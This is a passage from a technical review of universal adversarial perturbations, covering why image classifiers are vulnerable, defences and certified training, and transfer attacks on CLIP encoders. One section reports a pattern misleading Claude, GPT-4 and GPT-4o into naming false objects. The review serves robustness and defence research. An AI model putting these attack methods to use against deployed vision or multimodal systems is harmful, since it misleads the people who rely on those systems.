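| | Shafahi and colleagues | Mummadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide residual network, 95.2% clean accuracy | ResNet20, 93.25% clean accuracy |
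| Images used to build the pattern | 5,000 training images | 5,000 validation images |
| Images per step | 128 | 16 |
| Number of steps | 160 to 400 | 200 |
| Images used to test it | The test set | 512 test images |

The choice of test images matters least, since a sampling error of two points is too small to hide a difference of more than ten. The attack could matter a great deal. On Shafahi and colleagues' own network, the weakest of their four step rules left 42.6% accuracy at a budget of 8, an error rate of only 57%. A binary search would have put the network's robustness above 8 with that rule and below 8 with the three better ones. Mummadi and colleagues used sign steps, one of the better rules, but with only 16 images per step, which makes the direction of each step noisier. Their low cap on the loss may have weakened the search further, because with ten classes a label with a probability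 of 20% can still be the network's first choice.

The two networks were also trained differently, although both count as standard. Mummadi and colleagues describe theirs as regularised, meaning that training pushed it somewhat towards simpler solutions. In all their experiments they also used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others and makes a network less confident. Either technique could change how large a pattern has to be to break the network, or merely make the slopes less useful to an attacker.

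*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) reports a separate result for ResNet-20. Patterns built from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images gave more than 80% of 10,000 test images a chosen label at a "perturbation rate" of 5%. Only a tenth of the test images belong to any one class, so at least 70% were misclassified. The rate isn't the same measure as a cap on each pixel, but 5% is not far from the 5.9% of the scale that 14.9 represents. This makes it more plausible that ResNet-20 needs a somewhat larger pattern than the wide network. Neither group ran both attacks on both networks, which would show how much of the gap is due to the network and how much to the search.

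## 2018 to 2021: the directions that classify are the directions that fail

Mummadi and colleagues found networks that were about as accurate as standard ones on clean images but took a much larger universal perturbation to fool. Standard training doesn't produce such networks by itself. Jetley, Lord and Torr offer a reason in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They argue that a network is vulnerable along certain directions in image space because it uses those directions to tell the classes apart. On this view, a universal perturbation adds to every image something the network normally uses as evidence for a class.

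### Following a class score along one direction

Jetley and colleagues applied the curvature analysis of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to one class at a time. For the class "frog", they took images that the network had put in other classes, used DeepFool to move each one to the boundary with "frog", and ranked directions by the boundary's average curvature at those points. The boundaries of such networks consist of flat pieces, so they measured curvature by comparing slopes at nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary. They then moved random test images along a single direction and recorded the class score at each step.

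In a Network in Network model trained on CIFAR-10, adding or subtracting the pattern for one direction raised the frog score of almost any image. The model classified a deer overlaid with a faint diamond pattern as a frog. Changing images along another direction lowered the frog score, and the model assigned real frogs to other classes. Changes along the flat directions had hardly any effect.

The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. If $s$ is the image's component along the direction and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image, the score of class $c$ is roughly a sum of two separate functions:

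$$F_c(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_\perp).$$

The pattern changes only $G$, so it adds about the same amount to the frog score of every image. If it adds 8 and leaves the other scores unchanged, every image on which "frog" trailed the leading class by less than 8 is now classified as a frog. A linear classifier has the same property, but its $G$ is a straight line, whereas $G$ here is roughly symmetrical. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry reflects the natural world, where contrast often does not affect the class. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

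Their finding could also explain dominant labels. If each of the most effective directions belongs to a class, a pattern built from them will send many images to the same few classes.

### Removing directions from the image

Jetley and colleagues tested whether directions that can change a label also matter for classifying ordinary photographs. They chose a number of directions per class and projected the images onto the space those directions span, discarding everything else. A relatively small number of the most curved directions determined most of the network's decisions, while the flattest directions contributed far less.

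They projected perturbations from DeepFool, the one-step attack and the 2016 universal attack onto the same spaces. Sets of directions that contributed more to accuracy contained a larger share of the perturbations' length. For ImageNet, where second derivatives require too much computation, they used the singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, and the ranking by usefulness followed the same pattern.

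When images contained only the most curved directions, accuracy was almost identical on training and test images. A gap appeared only as less important directions were added. The vulnerable directions therefore capture patterns that also hold for new images, which is evidence that the weakness doesn't come from memorising quirks of the training set.

The clearest numbers come from a simple defence that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail and with it some of the directions an attack can use. Jetley and colleagues applied this to 2,000 ImageNet photographs before passing them to AlexNet. They used DeepFool perturbations computed for the undefended network, at their original strength and at multiples of it.

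| Side length after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original strength | Three times the strength | Ten times the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by almost ten points. At ten times its original strength, the attack again changed 88% of the labels, and the norm of the perturbations was still only about 1.5% of the norm of the images. An attacker who accounted for the shrinking when computing the perturbations could use smaller ones.

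These were per-image perturbations. Nobody retrained AlexNet to work without the missing detail, so the experiment measures what one trained network depends on. In the day and night example, removing the tint would cut the tint classifier's accuracy from 98% to 50% but leave the brightness classifier's accuracy unchanged. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues take the work to suggest that any gain in robustness must reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues make a narrower claim about robustness gained by suppressing the network's response to these directions, and they leave open the possibility that a network could use its input in a more sophisticated way.

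### The photograph as noise

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* reached a related view in 2020 without looking at decision boundaries at all. Its method compares three inputs: a photograph $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$. For each, an ImageNet network outputs 1,000 raw class scores, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. The Pearson correlation

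$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. If $L_c$ correlates more strongly with $L_b$ than with $L_a$, the perturbation has more influence on the output than the photograph.

To check the measure, the researchers added the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs and gave the sums to VGG-19. The network assigned 445 of the sums the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96% of these cases the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation. It assigned the other 555 a third label, and for these the two correlations were closer together.

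Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples*, give the correlations for a photograph of a lorikeet on VGG-19, a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet. In each table cell, the first number is the correlation between the combined scores and the photograph's scores, and the second is the correlation between the combined scores and the scores of whatever was added to the photograph.

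| Added to the photograph | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Per-image perturbation, any wrong label | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Per-image perturbation, chosen label | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Universal perturbation, any wrong label | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Universal perturbation, chosen label | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |

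An untargeted per-image perturbation changes the top label, but the scores as a whole still follow the photograph. A per-image perturbation has little effect on the scores without its photograph. Under a universal perturbation, the scores follow the pattern instead, and the photograph has about as little influence as random noise has in the first row, or less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that images behave like noise relative to it.

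These results come from only three photographs, and there are exceptions. One picture of a pineapple kept its label under both kinds of universal perturbation. In the untargeted case, the correlation was 0.96 for the picture and −0.11 for the perturbation. The picture also dominated when the researchers added a photograph of a jeep to it. Whether a universal perturbation succeeds thus depends partly on how strongly the network responds to the original photograph.

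### Patterns from unrelated photographs

If photographs are only background noise, an attacker should be able to build the pattern on almost any of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with gradient steps that raised the score of a chosen class on each image. Once that score led all others by 10, the image stopped contributing to the steps, much as Shafahi and colleagues had capped the loss. Zhang's team used ImageNet's own training images and three unrelated collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that received the chosen label at a budget of 10, averaged over eight labels.

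| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Pascal VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| VGG-19 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.3% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% |

The source of the photographs made little difference, but the search failed when simpler images replaced them. A "sea lion" pattern developed against VGG-19 on a plain white background was classified as "sea lion" on its own, but when it was added to photographs, the network gave only 0.1% of them that label. A pattern developed on random noise looked striped, and the network classified it as a zebra. The comparison with noise therefore shouldn't be taken literally. The pattern has to override the edges and textures of real photographs, so the search needs examples of them.

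Computing a universal perturbation takes few photographs if they come from the right dataset. On VGG-16, a perturbation computed from ten ImageNet photographs sent 66% of test images to the chosen label, compared with 0.7% for ten from Places365. With 1,000 photographs, both datasets gave about 82%.

Zhang and colleagues could see shapes like sea lions in the finished patterns, but other networks mostly did not label images with the patterns added as sea lions. A pattern made for VGG-19 produced that label on 76% of images for VGG-19 and 45% for the closely related VGG-16, but on at most 0.02% for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. It still changed 35% to 54% of the labels on those three networks. The pattern evidently contains features that VGG networks use to recognise a sea lion but some other accurate networks do not.

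### What a new network can learn from a pattern

If universal perturbations consist of features that classify, a classifier should be able to learn the classes from them. Park, Wei and colleagues tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), and also compared universal with per-image perturbations in other ways. They computed both kinds with the same gradient method and aimed each perturbation at a chosen label, so the only difference was whether one perturbation was shared across images. Most of their tests used ResNet-18 and ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "truck", assembled from ImageNet.

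Universal patterns looked more meaningful to people than per-image perturbations, which had no recognisable regions. The researchers cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of a universal pattern and tested each square separately. The squares that most often produced the label "bird" were the ones in which a person could see something like a bird.

Universal patterns also still worked on a good share of images when shifted. By contrast, when Park and colleagues shifted a per-image perturbation by more than eight pixels, its success rate fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The result for universal patterns is to be expected if the network largely ignores position. A photograph shifted to the left is still an ordinary photograph, so the pattern should work on it. If the photograph and pattern are then shifted back together, the photograph returns to its original place,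 the pattern ends up shifted to the right, and the network gives the same label as before. The shifted pattern therefore works on the original photograph.

Two copies of the same bird-like shape in different places can have a small inner product, so the small inner products between Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns are weaker evidence of diversity than they had thought. Park and colleagues found that repeated searches for one label gave patterns that looked alike, and they doubt that the inner product is the right measure. A standard network may have fewer distinct weaknesses than the number of nearly perpendicular patterns suggests.

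To measure how much class information the perturbations hold, they used an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues devised in 2019. They picked a random target label for each training image, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and gave the image that label. For example, a picture of a dog might get a perturbation towards "truck" and the label "truck". Such a training set makes no sense to a person, because only the perturbations are connected with the labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

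| Images and budget | Per-image perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 8/255 per value | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the universal patterns contain some class information, but far less than the per-image perturbations. Some of the information in the universal patterns could come from faint traces of robust features, such as overall shape. When Park and colleagues arranged the labels so that such traces matched the wrong class, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still above chance.

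The information disappeared gradually as more images shared a perturbation. Test accuracy was 57.1% when two images shared each perturbation and 57.4% when eight did, then dropped to 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Dividing the budget between two images can't explain why accuracy was lower than with per-image perturbations, because per-image perturbations of half the length gave 76.6%, slightly more than at full length.

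These results are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Jetley and colleagues, in which the universal directions are the main ones the network uses to classify. One possible explanation is that a network may respond strongly to a direction that carries little useful information. How much a direction helps on clean photographs depends on how far the classes differ along it, but an attacker can add more of it than any photograph contains. In the day and night example, natural tint varies by 3 in either direction, while the attacker may add 5. Jetley and colleagues also kept many directions at once, whereas a universal pattern is a single direction. None of these studies ran both tests on the same network.

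### A few units that outweigh the rest

In 2025, Sun and colleagues looked for the dominance of the pattern inside the network. They converted the outputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a layer's units into shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy of those shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is high when activity is spread over many units and low when a few outweigh the rest. For four units, $H$ is 1.39 when their shares are equal and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each.

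Researchers measured the entropy of activations in seven networks, using universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label. Near the input, perturbed and clean images had similar entropy. Towards the output, the entropy for perturbed images fell close to that of the perturbation alone. In a late layer of ResNet-50, entropy was 7.1 for clean photographs and 5.62 for perturbed ones, equivalent to about 1,200 and 280 equally active units.

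Democratic Training, the retraining that had made the ResNet-50 more resistant, uses this. It alters clean images with a few sign steps that lower the entropy of a late layer, then trains the network on both the clean and altered images, without computing a universal perturbation. On average, the retraining took 19 minutes and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

| Network and images | Chosen label, before | Chosen label, after | Accuracy under attack, before | Accuracy under attack, after |
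|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 61.7% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 19.5% | 54.9% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | 15.4% | 86.0% |
| Average of all seven networks | 79.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 69.3% |

The "after" columns use the patterns computed for the unrepaired networks. When Sun and colleagues computed new patterns against six repaired networks, these produced the chosen label on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the weakest network. The repaired networks still did better than the originals, but by much less than the drop to 2.8% suggests.

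The attack often lowers entropy but doesn't have to. The researchers modified the attack on ResNet-50 to keep entropy high while aiming for the chosen label. In one setting, entropy was 7.07, practically the clean value, and the success rate was 75.9%, compared with 76.4% without the extra condition. On VGG-19, patterns that aimed for any wrong label showed no clear difference in entropy. So a pattern can take over the output without concentrating activity in a few units. The repair still held the modified patterns to success rates of 0.1% or less, which suggests that it works for a broader reason than the one that inspired it.

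### Accurate networks without these directions

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, describes accuracy and vulnerability as related, citing Jetley and colleagues. The retrained networks of 2018 are evidence that vulnerability can still be reduced without losing much accuracy, since some gave up almost none on clean images.

Park and colleagues tested this more directly. They made a ResNet-18 robust by training it on per-image perturbations, then tested it with a universal "bird" pattern made for a standard copy of the network. As they increased the pattern's strength, the standard network labelled more and more images "bird", but the pattern had no effect on the robust network at any strength they tried. The robust network also had universal perturbations, but the one they computed for it was five times as long as the standard network's. The robust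 network classified 86.7% of clean images correctly, so it reached that accuracy without relying on the direction that made the standard network fail.

The training images largely determine which directions a network uses. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from images to the decision boundary separately for coarse and fine detail. On ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in the directions of coarse detail than in those of fine detail. When they swapped coarse and fine detail in the training images but kept the network's design the same, the distances largely swapped too.

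On CIFAR-10, the decision boundary was close to the images at every level of detail. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine detail from the training images and trained a network from scratch, it became insensitive to fine detail but still reached a test accuracy of 89.67%. A standard network can therefore use a direction, and be vulnerable along it, without needing it to classify accurately. The researchers argue that adversarial training exploits the same effect, because small changes to the training images make some features unreliable and the network stops responding to them. They measured distances for per-image changes, so the result is only indirect evidence about universal perturbations.

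Defenders of the view can reply that making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the abandoned directions contained nothing useful. Park and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 95.7% clean accuracy, nine points more than their robust one, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was almost 15 points. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on six networks, TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, kept 82% accuracy under universal perturbations but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Democratic Training lowered clean accuracy by only two points but kept only about two thirds accuracy under attack.

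The large losses in accuracy come mostly from training against per-image perturbations, though. Making a network resistant to universal ones has often reduced accuracy less. Park and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is because the patterns that many images share carry little class information, so ignoring them lowers accuracy only slightly. No study here tested that link directly. If it holds, standard training makes networks seriously vulnerable in return for a small gain, because its objective favors any feature that lowers the average clean loss even slightly and doesn't penalize features that an attacker can easily imitate.

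## 2020 to 2026: transformers, image-text models and guaranteed bounds

Up to 2018, nearly every classifier that researchers attacked with universal perturbations was a convolutional network. These networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, so a texture that activates a filter does so wherever it appears. If this design caused the weakness, classifiers built differently should resist better. Lee and colleagues' data-free attack scored low against the transformer DeiT3, but their search seems to suit convolutional networks, so the result doesn't show whether transformers resist universal perturbations better.

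### Networks without convolutions

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and computes at each layer how much information each square should take from every other. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into squares but combines them with ordinary fully connected layers. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran the same universal attack against both designs and four ResNets, at a budget of 10.

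All eight networks were trained on unaltered images. The transformers were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and two of the ResNets on a huge collection of photographs with hashtags. The test photographs came from a 2017 competition and belong to ImageNet's classes. Benz and colleagues reported error rates, which the table converts to accuracy.

| Network | Clean images | Pattern made for the network itself | Pattern made for ResNet-50 |
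|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | 90.7% | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| Transformer, large | 89.3% | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| MLP-Mixer, base size | 86.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| MLP-Mixer, large | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-18, hashtag photographs | 90.4% | 8.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-50, hashtag photographs | 96.3% | 12.9% | 43.0% |

Transformers therefore share this weakness with convolutional networks. When the attacker knows the network's weights, a universal perturbation reduces accuracy to 6% to 15% for transformers and 6% to 13% for ResNets. The transformers did better only against very small per-image perturbations. At a budget of 0.3, the error rate was 64% for the base transformer and 86% for ResNet-50, but at a budget of 3 it was above 99% for both. A universal budget of 10 may also be too large to reveal a difference,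 and Benz and colleagues did not look for the smallest universal perturbation that breaks each network.

The patterns made for the four ResNets lowered the transformers' accuracy by at most about four points, while the base transformer's pattern cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 93.0% to 62.8%. The 2016 experiments had left open whether networks share harmful directions because they learn from the same photographs or because they have similar designs. The ResNet patterns' small effect on the transformers suggests that design matters a good deal, although the transformers' extra training images could also have contributed. When Benz and colleagues filtered fine detail out of photographs, accuracy fell sooner on the ResNets than on the transformers. A network that depends less on fine detail would also be less sensitive to a pattern made of it.

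The Mixer results are harder to believe. Every pattern made for another network left the two Mixers with between 3.3% and 4.7% accuracy. Yet per-image perturbations made for the ResNets, at a larger budget of 16, made the Mixers misclassify only 24% to 36% of images. The base Mixer was also more robust than ResNet-50 to everyday corruptions such as noise and blur. Either almost any fixed pattern makes a Mixer fail, or the test was faulty. Testing a random pattern of the same size would help to decide which, but the comparison doesn't include one. Benz and colleagues write that they have no clear explanation.

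### The same weights under a better search

The older convolutional networks were also more vulnerable than the first measurements suggested. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published in 2017 with their own, called dynamic maximin. To make the attacker's task harder, dynamic maximin slightly adjusts the network's weights for each batch of images, and then the images themselves, so that the network classifies the clean images with more confidence. It then changes the pattern to raise the loss. A pattern that works against many slightly different versions of a network is less likely to depend on quirks of one set of weights or of a few hundred photographs.

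The method uses the modified weights only to build the pattern. The table lists fooling ratios measured on the original networks, at a budget of 10, with 500 or 10,000 sample images.

| Network | 2017 attack, 500 | Dynamic maximin, 500 | 2017 attack, 10,000 | Dynamic maximin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.7% | 96.1% | 84.3% | 97.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 15.9% | 88.1% | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 26.7% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 98.4% |
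| VGG-19 | 26.1% | 96.6% | 74.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% | 83.9% | 57.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 27.1% | 92.3% | 69.4% | 95.9% |

With 500 images, the new attack changed more than three times as many labels as the old one. The gap in the table is somewhat inflated because the old attack did worse in the rerun than in the original experiments, particularly on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Compared with the scores published in 2017, the new attack's gain with 10,000 images is about 13 points.

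Dynamic maximin's lead over other recent attacks is smaller. Zhang and colleagues report an average lead of 12 points with 500 images, but this is measured against SGA, the gradient-aggregation attack of 2023, and the average includes transfer to other networks. AT-UAP, from 2022, did better than SGA with 500 images. It averaged 86.6% on the attacked networks themselves, less than six points behind dynamic maximin.

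The measured robustness of these networks fell between 2017 and 2025, although the networks themselves did not change, because each attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage and better attacks raised that limit. For ResNet-152 and 500 photographs, the 2017 attack gave 18%, the gradient attack of 2018 19%, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues 47%, AT-UAP 80% and dynamic maximin 84%. The first two results alone would have suggested that an attacker with so few images could do little against this network.

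Weak attacks also distort comparisons between networks. In the rerun with 10,000 images, the 2017 attack made ResNet-152 look 27 points more robust than AlexNet, but under dynamic maximin the difference was four points. Most of the deeper network's apparent advantage therefore arose because the 2017 attack failed to find more effective perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues also computed patterns on four transformers and tested them on the five convolutional networks. These patterns changed an average of 40% to 55% of the labels, depending on the transformer, compared with 30% to 41% for patterns from the 2018 attack. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the patterns fooled the transformers themselves, or test patterns from convolutional networks on transformers. Their results agree with those of Benz and colleagues on transfer from transformers to convolutional networks, the only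 direction both groups tested.

### One pattern for many image-text models

Many image systems now rely on encoders that never trained on a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If $z_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image in a batch of $b$ pairs, $t_j$ that of its caption, $s$ a measure of similarity and $\tau$ an adjustable scale, half of the training loss is

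$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\log\frac{e^{s(z_j,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{b}e^{s(z_j,t_k)/\tau}}.$$

Half of CLIP's training loss is cross-entropy with the batch's captions in place of class names, and the other half exchanges the roles of images and captions. The loss is averaged over unaltered images, so, like ordinary classifier training, it leaves out perturbations. To classify a picture, a user encodes the name of each class and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

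Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern that would disturb many CLIP encoders. In broad terms, they built it using a pool of public encoders, working on only a few at a time and favouring those that the unfinished pattern disturbed least. They tested the result on nine other encoders, with transformer and convolutional designs, that they had not used to build it. The budget was 12, slightly above the usual 10.

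They measured success as the share of the clean score that the pattern removes, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 35% counts as 50%. The first two columns of figures are averages over the nine encoders. The last two columns are for FARE and TeCoA, two encoders adversarially trained at a budget of 2.

| Test images | Pattern from one encoder | Pattern from a pool of 64 | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
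| ImageNet | 31.2% | 63.4% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | 87.6% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 97.8% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Food | 49.9% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Traffic signs | 72.3% | 89.4% | 33.0% | 17.9% |
| Cars | 26.3% | 64.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Average of eight sets | 48.4% | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

The average also covers two datasets not listed, STL10 and the scene dataset SUN397. The best earlier pattern removed 51.6% of accuracy on average. A pattern made from an ordinary ImageNet classifier with Mopuri and colleagues' 2018 method removed 40.7%, so even the old patterns did considerable harm to encoders trained differently.

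Dominant labels appeared again on at least some of the image sets. With the pattern added, one of OpenAI's encoders labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray" and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship". On ImageNet, the most frequent label was "jay", given to only 18.0% of images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 could fall almost to zero because the set has 100 equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label is right 1% of the time.

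The encoders mattered more than the photographs used to build the pattern. With a pool of 16 encoders, replacing ImageNet's photographs with another collection lowered the average from 69.2% to 65.4%. But when Huang and colleagues switched to encoders trained on aerial imagery, the patterns looked like aerial images. This fits the view that universal perturbations resemble features the network learned from its training data.

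The low figures for FARE and TeCoA are evidence that the training objective matters, but they only measure how well existing patterns transfer, because nobody computed a new pattern against either encoder. The protection also depended on the kind of change. Patterns limited in Euclidean length, rather than by a cap on each value, removed 58.3% of FARE's accuracy and 27.0% of TeCoA's. A conspicuous patch removed about 96% of the accuracy of both.

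Systems that generate text from pictures have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues tested four such systems, released around 2023, that use CLIP-type image encoders. The same pattern lowered their scores for captioning everyday photographs by 29% to 64%, even though the attack did not involve any of their language models.

### Reaching ordinary classifiers through CLIP

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP as a stand-in for classifiers the attacker can't see. Their method, UnivIntruder, needs a public CLIP model, the names of the classes and a collection of unrelated photographs. It searches for a single pattern that shifts CLIP's response towards a chosen class and away from the others. During the search, it randomly distorts the images so that the pattern doesn't depend on their exact position or size.

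The targets were 85 classifiers trained in the standard way on four image sets. On average, they assigned the chosen label to 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 94.5% of CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet, where the chosen label was "hen", the rate was 77% for ResNets, 63% for vision transformers and 41% for Swin, another transformer design. Three older attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted to work through CLIP had average success rates between 9% and 28%.

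These figures are for a budget of 32, more than three times the usual size for universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 92.9% at a budget of 24 and to 71.1% at 16. Ten volunteers could see most of the patterns at 32, though they still recognised what the pictures showed. The results show that ordinary classifiers share weaknesses with CLIP, but they aren't directly comparable with fooling ratios at a budget of 10.

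Xu and colleagues also tested thirteen CIFAR-10 classifiers defended with adversarial training. Under attack, these classifiers gave the chosen label to 15% to 30% of images and still labelled 56% to 64% correctly. An ordinary classifier in the same study labelled about 1% correctly. As with FARE and TeCoA, the attack did not use the defended networks' weights, so a pattern designed against those networks could do more damage.

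At a budget of 16, on 100 photographs each, the attack also misled image-search services and three chat systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the false object the attacker intended in 80% of cases, and named it without the real object in 52%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 34% for GPT-4, and 54% and 16% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced these three chat systems, whose developers have not disclosed enough about their training to use the results as evidence about standard training.

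### What a certificate proves

Attacks can show that a network is weak but never that it is safe, because the next search may succeed. Certified accuracy closes that gap from the other side. It is a number $A$ with a proof that, for every pattern $v$ within the budget set $S$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{k}(x_i+v)=y_i\big]\ \ge\ A,$$

where the sum counts the images that the network still labels correctly. No pattern, known or unknown, can push accuracy on those $N$ images below $A$.

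The simplest proofs treat each pixel value as an interval. With a budget of 8, a value of 128 becomes the range from 120 to 136. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ into intervals with centres $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A step that sets negative values to zero also sets any negative end of an interval to zero. If the right class's score interval after the last layer lies entirely above that of every other class, no change within the budget can alter the label.

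For the day and night classifiers with a budget of 5, a day scene's brightness of 20 gives an interval from 15 to 25. This interval excludes zero, so the label is certain. The scene's tint of 3 gives an interval from −2 to 8, which doesn't guarantee the label because it includes zero.

Proofs about universal perturbations can guarantee higher accuracy by considering several images together. For example, the tint classifier can't be certified on an ordinary day scene or an ordinary night scene alone, so checking them separately gives a certified accuracy of zero. But a shift that makes the day scene look like night must lower the tint, which leaves the night scene correctly classified. No single shift can cause errors on both, so the certified accuracy for the pair is 50%.

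Doing this for thousands of images at once takes too much computation, so Xu and Singh certify sets of five images and average the results. The average is a valid lower limit for the whole test set because the pattern that is worst for the whole set can do no more harm to any five images than the pattern that is worst for those five. The limit may be far too low, both because each set of five gets its own worst pattern and because the verifier can't always prove a true statement. Intervals are especially imprecise because they let each value reach its extreme independently of the others.

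### Training for a certificate

Loose proofs are of little use on a network that was not trained for them. Certified training adjusts the weights to lower a proven upper bound on the loss. Earlier methods did this for perturbations computed separately for each image, and their networks lost much of their accuracy on unperturbed images. In 2024, Xu and Singh introduced CITRUS, the first certified training method for universal perturbations.

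For each batch of five images, CITRUS computes a harmful change for every image. It then adds each change to the other four images, draws a small box around each result and uses intervals to bound the loss throughout the box. It leaves out each image's own change, on the reasoning that a change matters to a universal attacker only if it also harms other images. When Xu and Singh included the images' own changes, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy hardly changed, from 39.9% to 40.1%.

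The table compares CITRUS with the per-image method that had the highest certified accuracy in each setting.

| Images and budget | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best per-image method, clean | Best per-image method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25.5/255 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 76.5/255 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
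| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

The main gain is in clean accuracy. The certified figures differ by less than two points in every row, and the older methods are ahead in two rows. On handwritten digits, the guarantee barely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, however, the CITRUS network's clean accuracy was 31 points below the 94.3% of a network trained with universal adversarial training in the same comparison. For photographs in 200 classes, the classifier is wrong on most clean images even at a budget of a single step.

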